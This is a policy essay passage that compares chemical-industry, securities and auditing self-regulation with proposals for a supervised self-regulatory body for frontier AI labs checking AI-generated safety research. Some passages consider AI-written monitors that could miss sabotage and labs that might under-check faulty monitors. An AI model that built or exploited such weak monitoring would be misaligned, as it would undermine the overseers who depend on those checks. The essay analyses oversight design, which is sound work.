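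Supporters can answer that a lab that cut corners alone might lose staff, customers and political goodwill, so no lab would gain by cheating while the others complied. The body would then mostly need to show each lab that the others were complying. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that both offers depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping at once, on terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first. A lab might make such a conditional offer because it sincerely wanted to cooperate or because it expected never to have to honour it.

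### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that only people living within a few miles of a chemical plant distinguished between individual companies and the industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

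The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes that began in Canada in the mid-1980s. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Nash studied such codes across American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government considered untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

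Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes did not set results that companies had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes" without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

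A similar code for AI-generated safety work might require every lab to have a process for checking its agents' research and let each lab grade its own process. A lab could then comply without catching any more errors.

King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care had reduced pollution. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their emissions, and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry.

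Large, well-known companies and those that depended most on chemicals were more likely to belong. This supports the idea of a shared fate, since these companies had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. But companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox suggest that membership protected them, because outsiders found it harder to tell good companies from bad ones when all of them followed the same code.

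Members reduced their emissions no faster than non-members. In some comparisons they were slower, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a trade association could have pointed to a large improvement that its programme had not caused. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

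Later researchers tried harder to separate the programme's effects from existing differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, predicted membership from factors such as whether a company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed. They estimated that the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution at members' plants by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution in their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

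The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership in the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents. Even that smaller effect saved about $180 million a year.

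The threshold model plausibly explains these opposite results. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, so the company bears a large share of the loss. Much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. Companies that share safety advice will readily use it to avoid explosions, but they have less reason to spend money on cleaner air for other people.

Labs would probably follow a shared standard for catching bad training methods in AI-generated safety work, because those methods cost them money. They have less reason to pay for catching faulty monitors, which may not hurt their sales, so a voluntary body would be weakest at enforcing a standard for monitors, where the public most needs one.

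### What certification changed

*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) had identified collective-action problems in Responsible Care before King and Lenox published their results. After they published, the industry made substantial changes. It told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In the same article, Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

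From 2005, every member had to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certification may still have had an effect too small for these studies to detect, especially on accidents, which are rare.

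King was more optimistic in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, where he credited the industry with responding constructively and cited his 2005 paper with Lenox and Ann Terlaak on members' improved environmental management. The later studies deserve more weight on certification because they compare plants before and after it became compulsory. King also reported that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern about the dangers of making chemicals. This benefited members, but a programme can reduce public concern without improving safety.

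The results were probably disappointing because certifiers checked whether a company had the right management system, not whether it polluted less. The trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, still reports its results in a way that makes the programme's effect hard to judge. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 facilities with third-party audits and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but those figures alone cannot show whether members did better than other companies.

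An AI consortium could make the same mistake by certifying that a lab has a review committee and a written policy on AI-generated research. A certifier would learn more by rerunning a sample of the research.

### When voluntary programmes work

Some voluntary programmes change behaviour, though economists disagree about how often. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite studies on both sides. The two favourable studies examined 33/50, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Other economists studied 33/50 and concluded that it had not worked. Unlike 33/50, Responsible Care had no numerical targets of this kind and was run by a trade association instead of a regulator.

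According to King's summary of the research, a successful programme needs a way to punish members that break the rules, clear and impartial checks on compliance, and a forum in which members can revise the rules. His best example comes from Port Lincoln in Australia, where fishermen agreed to catch fewer tuna and lobsters and ended up making more money. Protecting the stock also protected their future income. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies were instead protecting a shared reputation, which they could improve through public relations as well as cleaner factories.

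A catastrophe could kill AI labs' own staff and destroy their businesses, so the labs have a stronger personal interest in safety than most polluters do. But many smaller failures would mainly damage their reputation, and a consortium could respond to those with public relations rather than by enforcing its standard.

King and Lenox think self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but do not compete with it. The nuclear regulator backed INPO. King and Lenox also mention the film industry's independent ratings board and journalists or campaign groups that publicise bad performance. They could do their study only because federal law made chemical plants report their emissions. No comparable database records which AI-generated results labs have relied on or how many turned out to be wrong, so an outsider could not repeat the study for AI.

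### What the labs have promised and done

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments, published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, include promises to test models inside and outside the company, protect unreleased model weights, and join a forum that would "develop, advance, and adopt shared standards". Five days after the first commitments, four of the original seven companies founded the Frontier Model Forum. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the commitments did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model. The commitments therefore included a duty to test but no acceptance criterion. Ee and O'Brien also doubted how much force the promises would have without legislation.

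Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no points and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

This is better news for supporters than the early results from Responsible Care, which dirtier companies tended to join. But it doesn't show that the Forum improved anyone's behaviour. Its members include the developers of the most advanced models, the main focus of the commitments, and all six members were among the first to sign. A low score can also mean that a company kept its safety work private, since most of the commitments didn't require publication.

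Scores were higher where compliance was easy or good for business. Every company described what its models could do, as it would for customers anyway. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, although some may have kept quiet about their security for good reasons. Only Google and Inflection provided enough evidence that they had empowered their trust and safety teams. Two researchers scored the points separately and disagreed on about a quarter of them, partly because the commitments were vague. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilling them.

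At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies made a promise that could be much more expensive to keep. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, define intolerable levels of risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had failed to publish a framework. Publishing a framework is much easier than cancelling a model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) counted 12 companies that published frameworks in 2025 but described implementation as mixed.

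AI companies could improve their safety frameworks considerably at fairly low cost. Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calculated that a company adopting every leading practice already in use at one of its peers would score 51%, almost triple the median. A consortium could therefore achieve a lot just by getting members to copy one another. Members are most likely to agree on this kind of standard because at least one company has already shown that each part is affordable.

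The Future of Life Institute's index gives the most recent scores. In July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table combines some of these grades with the White House scores.

| Company | In the Forum? | White House commitments, to end of 2024 | Safety Index, winter 2025 | Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 83% | C+ | C |
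| Anthropic | Yes | 80% | C+ | C+ |
| Google (the index grades Google DeepMind) | Yes | 77% | C | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | 73% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | Yes | 67% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | 67% | D | D+ |
| Nvidia | No | 50% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | No | Did not sign | D | F |

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns, so a different panel might have graded more generously. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). It also said it was risky for a handful of companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google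 DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai).

The grades matter less than the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. All four belong to the Forum.

### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic's case is the best known. In 2023 it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced that promise with a weaker one and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's main reason was the competition that Thomas described. It also argued that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest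 safeguards. In exchange, it promised regular Risk Reports and more outside review.

Critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in July 2024, writing that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety promises that reduced their returns. In the threshold model, stronger competition increases *B*, the benefit of going ahead. If *B* rises from 1 to 5 for a lab that bears a tenth of the loss, the highest chance of a fault it will accept rises from about 9% to 34%. A lab could sincerely promise to stay at the lower figure and, a few years later, stand to lose a lot by keeping that promise.

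Supporters can reasonably say that Anthropic abandoned a promise it had made alone, and that a joint standard would remove its main reason for doing so. The Forum had no common rule on pausing, so it had nothing to enforce when its members changed their policies. Still, four companies that already met in the same consortium retreated from similar promises instead of agreeing on a shared one.

A retreat by one lab can also encourage others to retreat. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all consider how much risk their models add beyond that from competitors' models. This is often sensible, since withholding a model achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But suppose a rival's release cuts the extra loss that a lab's faulty work would cause from 99 to 33. The lab's limit would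 rise from about 9% to 23%, and its own release could then give the next lab a reason to raise its limit too.

Labs sometimes accept large costs for a principle. Anthropic was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model and lost a Pentagon contract as a result. It also postponed the main training of its next model. Anthropic made both decisions for itself, however, and a group of competitors would find it harder to impose a similar cost on a member that disagreed.

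### What would settle the matter

Supporters of self-regulation would have their best evidence if a consortium publicly punished one of its leading members. For example, the planned Standards Authority might require independent replication, and Google might release a model based on a study that only its own agents had checked. The authority would then publish the breach, and Google would withdraw the model for six weeks while another team repeated the study. If this happened without a government threat, it would be hard to maintain that voluntary bodies never enforce expensive rules. Punishing a small member or issuing a private warning would be much weaker evidence.

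Critics would have a strong case if a consortium knew about a serious breach by a leading lab and did nothing. A long period without punishments could mean either that every member complied or that nobody enforced the rules. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know how many AI-generated results each member had relied on for a release, how many of those it had replicated first, and how many replications had failed.

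Even with those figures, researchers could not repeat King and Lenox's comparison of about 1,500 companies, because there are only about a dozen frontier developers. They could instead compare each lab's work before and after a rule took effect. If members replicated 30 of 100 important results in the year before the rule and 80 of 100 in the year after, while labs outside the consortium stayed near 30, the rule probably caused much of the increase. An auditor would have to choose the results, since a lab choosing its own could pick the ones it had replicated.

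New pledges alone will not show whether a voluntary body will hold its members to a costly standard. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes them as the latest in a series of pledges. The Joint Commitment's 31 December deadline for hiring auditors is easier to check. Critics will have some new evidence if a company misses it and the other signatories say nothing, but supporters will have very little if all six companies meet it, because hiring an auditor costs a lab almost nothing compared with delaying a model.

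## Does government supervision keep a self-regulator honest?

A supervised SRO could fine a lab that missed its deadline for hiring an auditor, which the other signatories of the Joint Commitment cannot do. But the labs would help run the SRO and might use it to go easy on themselves, which the supervisor is supposed to prevent. FINRA and its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), are the longest test of whether this works, because the SEC has supervised one or the other since 1939. They regulate brokers, so applying their record to AI-generated safety work is an inference.

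### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s the NASD both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed it. Dealers called market makers each posted a bid, the price at which they would buy a stock, and a higher ask, the price at which they would sell it. Most prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined 100 actively traded stocks and found that dealers in 70 of them, including Apple, almost never used odd eighths such as $20.125 or $20.375. The inside spread, the gap between the best bid and the best ask, was therefore at least 25 cents.

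The SEC's report on the affair, published in August 1996, illustrates the inside spread with three dealers. Dealer A bids $20.00 and asks $20.75, B bids $20.25 and asks $21.00, and C bids $20.50 and asks $21.25. The best bid is C's and the best ask is A's, so the inside spread is 25 cents. Suppose A is willing to sell at $20.625 but quotes only in even eighths of a dollar. A customer buying 1,000 shares then pays $20,750 instead of $20,625, and never finds out about the extra $125. About 74 billion shares changed hands on Nasdaq in 1994, and an extra cent a share on half of them would have come to $370 million.

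Dealers had a good reason to police one another. They usually filled their customers' orders themselves, at the best price any dealer displayed, so one dealer who narrowed the spread reduced everyone's profit. Traders told the SEC that anyone who broke the convention could expect harassing phone calls and that some dealers would refuse to trade with him. Many traders had learned the convention as juniors and thought of it as professional manners.

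The Justice Department found no evidence that the dealers had all agreed in a "smoke-filled room" to avoid odd-eighth quotes. It sued anyway, alleging that the convention amounted to price fixing. Some economists doubted that there was collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argued that ordinary economic differences between stocks, together with brokers' habit of sending orders to preferred dealers, could explain the pattern. The SEC replied that the same dealers also traded the same stocks on Instinet, a private system whose prices did not affect what the public paid. On Instinet, they used odd and even eighths about equally.

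The NASD had known about the convention since at least 1990. That June its Trading Committee, which consisted largely of market makers, discussed it and decided to leave it to a traders' association. In 1992 a senior executive warned the NASD's management that dealers were pressuring anyone who narrowed spreads. Management did not investigate. After Christie and Schultz's findings reached the press, the NASD publicly denied the problem and set out to discredit them with its own research. One of its contracts with an outside economist let it block publication by paying $1,000.

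The NASD could be strict when that suited the dealers. Dealers disliked traders who used an automatic system for small orders, which held dealers to their displayed prices, and the NASD made violations of that system's rules a priority. But a trader whose dealer had refused to honour a displayed price had to complain in writing and might wait months. From 1991 to 1994, the NASD brought only six cases over such refusals against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included most of the largest firms. In 1995, while the SEC was investigating, it brought 13.

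The NASD did respond once its supervisor, the SEC, was scrutinizing it. But as early as 1963, SEC staff had described Nasdaq's forerunners "holding hands" to restrain competition, and the SEC opened this investigation only after academics, journalists and lawsuits had drawn attention to the problem. In 1996 the SEC conceded that it shared responsibility for preventing what had happened.

People from outside the industry then replaced member firms as the majority on the NASD's board for the first time. The NASD put its regulatory work and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries. Industry committees lost their power to veto disciplinary cases, and professional hearing officers began to preside over those cases. The NASD also promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years, mostly on surveillance and enforcement.

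Besides relying on governance, the SEC had already proposed rules requiring dealers to show the public the better prices they offered on private systems. Even so, Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found signs that some anticompetitive practices had continued. Their results were consistent with the prediction that dealers would use odd prices more when they could quote anonymously.

### Stanford and Madoff

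A board with more outsiders did not prevent the next failures. In 2009 four of FINRA's public governors investigated why its examiners had missed two enormous frauds. Their *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) is blunt about what went wrong.

Allen Stanford's brokerage in Houston sold certificates of deposit issued by his own bank in Antigua. Between 2003 and 2005 the NASD received credible warnings from at least five sources. One was an anonymous letter, apparently from an insider, that called the business a "massive Ponzi scheme". An analyst at the NASD had learned in training that certificates of deposit generally weren't securities, so he decided the NASD had no jurisdiction and referred the letter to the SEC. In July 2005 the SEC's office in Fort Worth sent the NASD a five-page letter explaining why the bank's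 returns were "too good to be true". The NASD's Dallas office cut its investigation short, again over doubts about jurisdiction, and the firm got a $10,000 fine for its advertising.

Each regulator had warned the other. SEC examiners had visited the firm in October 2004, and the SEC's summary of that visit records a referral to its enforcement staff. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates that month, and about $7.2 billion by the time the SEC shut the scheme down in February 2009.

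FINRA's jurisdiction is limited. It cannot enforce the Investment Advisers Act, the law for people who manage clients' investments for a fee, and it can't demand information directly from banks or hedge funds. But Bowsher and colleagues found that it had not used all its power. Its rule on ethical conduct covers much more than securities, and the SEC had once upheld a penalty for an employee who misused a colleague's credit card. With a rule that broad, FINRA could surely have asked more questions about Stanford's certificates.

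The limits mattered more in Bernard Madoff's case. FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* states that FINRA or the NASD had examined his brokerage at least every other year for two decades. Madoff ran the fraud through an advisory business that he kept on a separate floor and hid from FINRA. In 2006 the firm registered with the SEC as an investment adviser. Its filing listed $17 billion of clients' assets, although the firm was telling FINRA that it held none. FINRA operated the database containing the filing, but its examiners could not access it directly.

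FINRA's examiners had other clues. In the third quarter of 2006 the firm reported a new kind of income, "commissions", which made up 23% of its revenue. FINRA's software flagged new income only if it exceeded 25% of revenue. An examiner noticed the commissions anyway, asked about them and accepted a plausible answer without requesting documents. Bowsher and colleagues wanted FINRA to end its "virtual total reliance on data provided by member firms".

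FINRA set up a whistleblower office in 2009, gave examiners more training on fraud and planned a dedicated fraud unit. The committee also wanted Congress to give FINRA authority over investment advisers, but Congress has not done so.

According to the review, the man who ran the NASD's Dallas office until 2003 became head of compliance at Stanford's firm in 2006. The committee found nothing to suggest that this had compromised the examinations. Still, examiners who might later want a job at a firm have a reason not to antagonize it, which is a concern for anyone designing an SRO for AI.

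### Brokers who offend again

Two large frauds can't show how well FINRA handles ordinary misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) covers about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA at some point between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, defined as outcomes such as a settled customer complaint, a regulatory penalty or a criminal conviction. Among current advisers with a record, 27% had more than one offence. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

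Almost half of the advisers who committed misconduct had left their firm by the following year. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, often at a firm that already employed more people with misconduct records. At some large firms, more than one adviser in seven had a record, compared with one in 36 at another. FINRA publishes these records so that investors can avoid bad advisers, but many investors evidently don't check them.

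Brokers can also get allegations deleted from their records. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021), in *Deleting misconduct*, found 6,660 requests for deletion, or expungement, between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12% of the allegations that customers and firms had reported. When arbitrators in FINRA's system ruled on the merits, they approved 84% of the requests. The brokers who won were later 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct, which would be unlikely if most of the deleted allegations had been false.

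Brokers who seek to have their records deleted may be more prone to misconduct than other brokers. To separate that from the effect of winning, Honigsberg and Jacob relied on the random assignment of arbitrators to cases. Brokers who won their requests were more likely to reoffend than those who lost, which suggests that deletion itself does some harm. Egan and colleagues used the same public records, which omit deleted cases, so they probably undercounted misconduct.

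FINRA eventually tightened the process. It sent the SEC a proposal in September 2020 but withdrew it in July 2021 because state regulators and investors' lawyers thought it too weak, according to Schoeff in *SEC approves Finra expungement reform proposal*. The SEC approved a revised version in April 2023. Since October 2023, a panel has had to agree unanimously to recommend deletion, according to FINRA's notice. The SEC's order also lets state regulators take part when a broker requests deletion separately from a customer's case.

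The revision was stricter because people outside both FINRA and the industry could read the first draft and object. A self-regulatory organization for AI might keep a public register of safety research that failed replication, and labs would ask it to remove entries for much the same reasons that brokers ask FINRA to. Whoever decided those requests would need to hear from someone other than the lab.

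### The defence of FINRA

FINRA regulates actively enough that it would be hard to call it a front for the brokers. In a typical year between 2004 and 2008, according to Bowsher and colleagues, it and its predecessors expelled 21 firms, barred 433 people, collected about $97 million in fines and won $105 million for customers. FINRA's staff carried out more than 2,100 routine examinations a year and about 5,000 more in response to complaints and tips.

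These figures measure effort, though, and Kahn cites critics who think the effort is aimed mostly at the wrong people. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it applied the label to none in the first year. A consultancy that works for investors' lawyers counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

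The SEC has had several chances to abandon self-regulation and has kept it each time. Until 1983, brokers could stay out of the NASD and be regulated directly by the SEC, but Congress then required most of them to join an SRO. The 1996 report still argued that industry members know their business better than officials do and save the government money. In 2004 the SEC asked for comments on alternatives, including regulating brokers itself, and in 2007 it approved the merger that created FINRA. The SEC's continued support is some evidence in favor of self-regulation, since few people have seen more of FINRA's failings than SEC officials. But the SEC isn't a neutral judge, because it would need a much bigger budget to do FINRA's work.

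Supporters of self-regulation have a stronger argument when they ask whether a government agency would have done better. The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that SEC examiners had also missed Madoff's fraud. They had never obtained trading data from an independent source, which would probably have exposed it. Egan and colleagues found that about 11% of advisers registered only with FINRA and 12% of those registered only with the SEC had a disclosure on their record, a category that includes bankruptcies as well as misconduct. The two groups do different work for different clients under different legal duties, so the comparison is very imperfect, but the similar rates make it hard to blame FINRA's problems on self-regulation alone.

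FINRA also published the 2009 review, although the review made it look careless. It is hard to imagine the NASD doing that in 1994, and the greater role of public governors after 1996 is probably part of the reason for the change.

### A dozen members instead of thousands

At the end of 2008 FINRA had about 560 examiners for some 4,800 firms in its main examination programme, or one for every eight or nine firms. An SRO for AI might have a dozen members, as Thomas expects, and with 60 examiners it could keep five at every lab all year, where they would get to know the lab's research agents and the people who approve the agents' work. But in Madoff's case, more visits would not have helped much if the examiners had gone on accepting what the firm told them. Examiners at a lab would have to rerun some of the research instead of reading the lab's account of it.

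A small membership also makes capture more likely. FINRA can expel 21 firms in a year and lose less than half a percent of its members. If an AI regulator with a dozen member labs suspended one, it would be acting against a twelfth of its membership, and possibly against the former employer of its best staff. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy supports an SRO for AI, but he thinks the small number of labs makes capture an especially important problem. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that even a majority of public governors may not be enough, because their own conflicts of interest can change over time. Even at the start, it would be hard to find people who understand frontier AI and have no ties to any of the labs.

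The odd-eighths convention survived in a market with about 500 dealers, and a dozen labs could sustain something similar much more easily. Suppose they replicate one another's AI-generated research, and each notices that when it reports a failure at a rival, the rival soon reports one back. After a year or so they might be failing only 1% of one another's results, without anyone having broken a rule or agreed to anything. A supervisor could detect this as the SEC did using Instinet, by looking at how the same people behave where the incentive is missing. If the labs' researchers failed 15% of comparable results when they didn't know whose work they were checking, the 1% would be hard to explain innocently.

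FINRA also gets a lot of help from the public that an AI regulator would not. In 2009 it was receiving about 25,000 complaints and tips a year, and about half of the misconduct disclosures in Egan and colleagues' data came from disputes that ended in the customer's favour. Investors can see losses on their account statements, but customers would get no such record if an AI-written monitor missed sabotage. The overcharged buyers on Nasdaq are a closer parallel, since they didn't know they were losing money. Two academics found the pattern because the quotes were available to study, whereas labs keep most of their safety research private.

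Employees would have to make much of the complaint traffic instead. Several of the warnings about Stanford came from people who said they had worked for him, and those warnings were correct, but the NASD had no system for showing all the warnings to one person. An SRO for AI would need to send any serious allegation about safety evidence straight to senior staff and copy it to the supervisor, so that neither could assume the other was dealing with it.

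An SRO would also need authority over the part of the lab where the important work happens. If it could examine only models about to be released, it would be in the position FINRA was in with Madoff, inspecting one part of the firm while the fraud went on in another.

### Rules that keep rivals out

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who accused the leading American labs of forming a cartel in the name of safety, worried more about strict rules aimed at other companies than about lax ones. The NASD had both problems. It neglected rules that the big dealers found inconvenient, while its New York committee, made up mostly of people from dealer firms, gave extra scrutiny to applicants who planned to use the automatic system for small orders. Some applicants waited a long time, and others were admitted only after accepting restrictions that had no basis in the NASD's written rules.

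A technical standard for AI-generated safety work could have the same effect without anyone mentioning competition. Suppose the SRO requires a second team to replicate important results using another company's model that is at least as capable as the one that did the research. The leading labs could use one another's models, but a smaller developer would have to buy access from a competitor and show it unpublished work. The SRO could reasonably defend the requirement on safety grounds, since a weaker model might miss errors, and a supervisor without its own experts would struggle to tell whether safety was the real motive.

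Thomas had dealt with part of this objection before Gomez made it, by letting the supervisor control the threshold and reject rules. If the supervisor also handled admissions, this design would have removed the power that the NASD's New York committee abused. But it would do little for Cohere, which is Canadian, because it gives foreign labs no vote. If Cohere trained a large enough model, only its competitors would vote on its safety standards. Giving foreign members a vote on technical rules, or at least a guaranteed hearing before the supervisor, would be fairer.

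Hoefer also wants to prevent an SRO's members from deciding who belongs. Under his proposal, any compulsory scheme would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, and the SRO would have to show that it had not become a cartel. Congress would need better evidence of this than the SRO's own account.

### Counting the supervisor's corrections

The most useful evidence would be a record of how the supervisor responded to the SRO's proposals, including those it never formally rejected. In March 1994 the NASD asked to replace its automatic system with one that gave dealers 15 seconds to decline a small order. The SEC had doubts, and the NASD withdrew the plan. FINRA also withdrew its first expungement proposal, and a count of rejections would miss both. However, the SEC did not stop everything the dealers wanted, since it had temporarily approved other NASD rules that restricted the automatic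 system.

An approval rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether supervision works. If a supervisor approves 95 out of 100 proposals unchanged, the SRO may be writing good rules, or it may have learned the least that the supervisor will accept. It would help to know how many of the other five became stricter for the largest members. The Cato Institute article suggests that evaluators audit one another and publish measures of their performance, which would show who was too lenient. Similarly, a supervisor could have its own staff re-evaluate 40 pieces of AI-generated safety work that the SRO had accepted. Rejecting only one would suggest that the SRO was fairly reliable, while rejecting 12, most of them from the three biggest labs, would be good evidence of capture.

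How quickly a supervisor acts matters as much as the direction in which it pushes the self-regulator. The SEC's report on the odd eighths came six years after the Trading Committee discussed them. The first warnings about Stanford reached the NASD more than five years before his scheme ended. The SEC eventually acted in both cases, but a frontier lab can replace its best model several times in a year. Supporters of a supervised SRO for AI would have a strong case if, within the SRO's first two years, the supervisor tightened a rule that most of the labs had backed, before a newspaper report or an accident forced it to.

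## Does it matter who picks and pays the checkers?

A standards body that writes a strict criterion may still depend on someone else to apply it. If the replication rule in the specimen criteria let each lab hire its own second team, a lab could keep hiring a team that rarely found problems. Nobody has measured how often that would happen with AI-generated safety work. But companies in other industries have chosen and paid their own checkers for decades, and researchers and official inquiries have studied the results.

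### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. An auditor who filed false readings could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a factory could buy an audit for as little as $200, and the price was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably weren't taking them.

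Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants, chose about half at random, and changed four things for that half over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other plants reported paying about 24,000.
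- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more than the others.

The colleges also checked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to pass but not low enough to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

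The new arrangement cut false reports of this kind by about 80%. Firms that audited plants in both groups at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely high readings at plants outside the scheme, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking the extreme readings were genuine.

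Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who expected a repeat check would still gain from a reputation for leniency if plants chose their own auditors.

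The regulator's willingness to act probably mattered too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of these plants. A frontier lab would have much less to fear from an honest report if no one with power over the lab was going to read it.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for these grades until the early 1970s, when the agencies began charging the issuers, who sell the bonds and want high grades. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's gave higher ratings on average than Standard & Poor's while only Moody's charged issuers, and that Standard & Poor's ratings rose to the same level after it switched.

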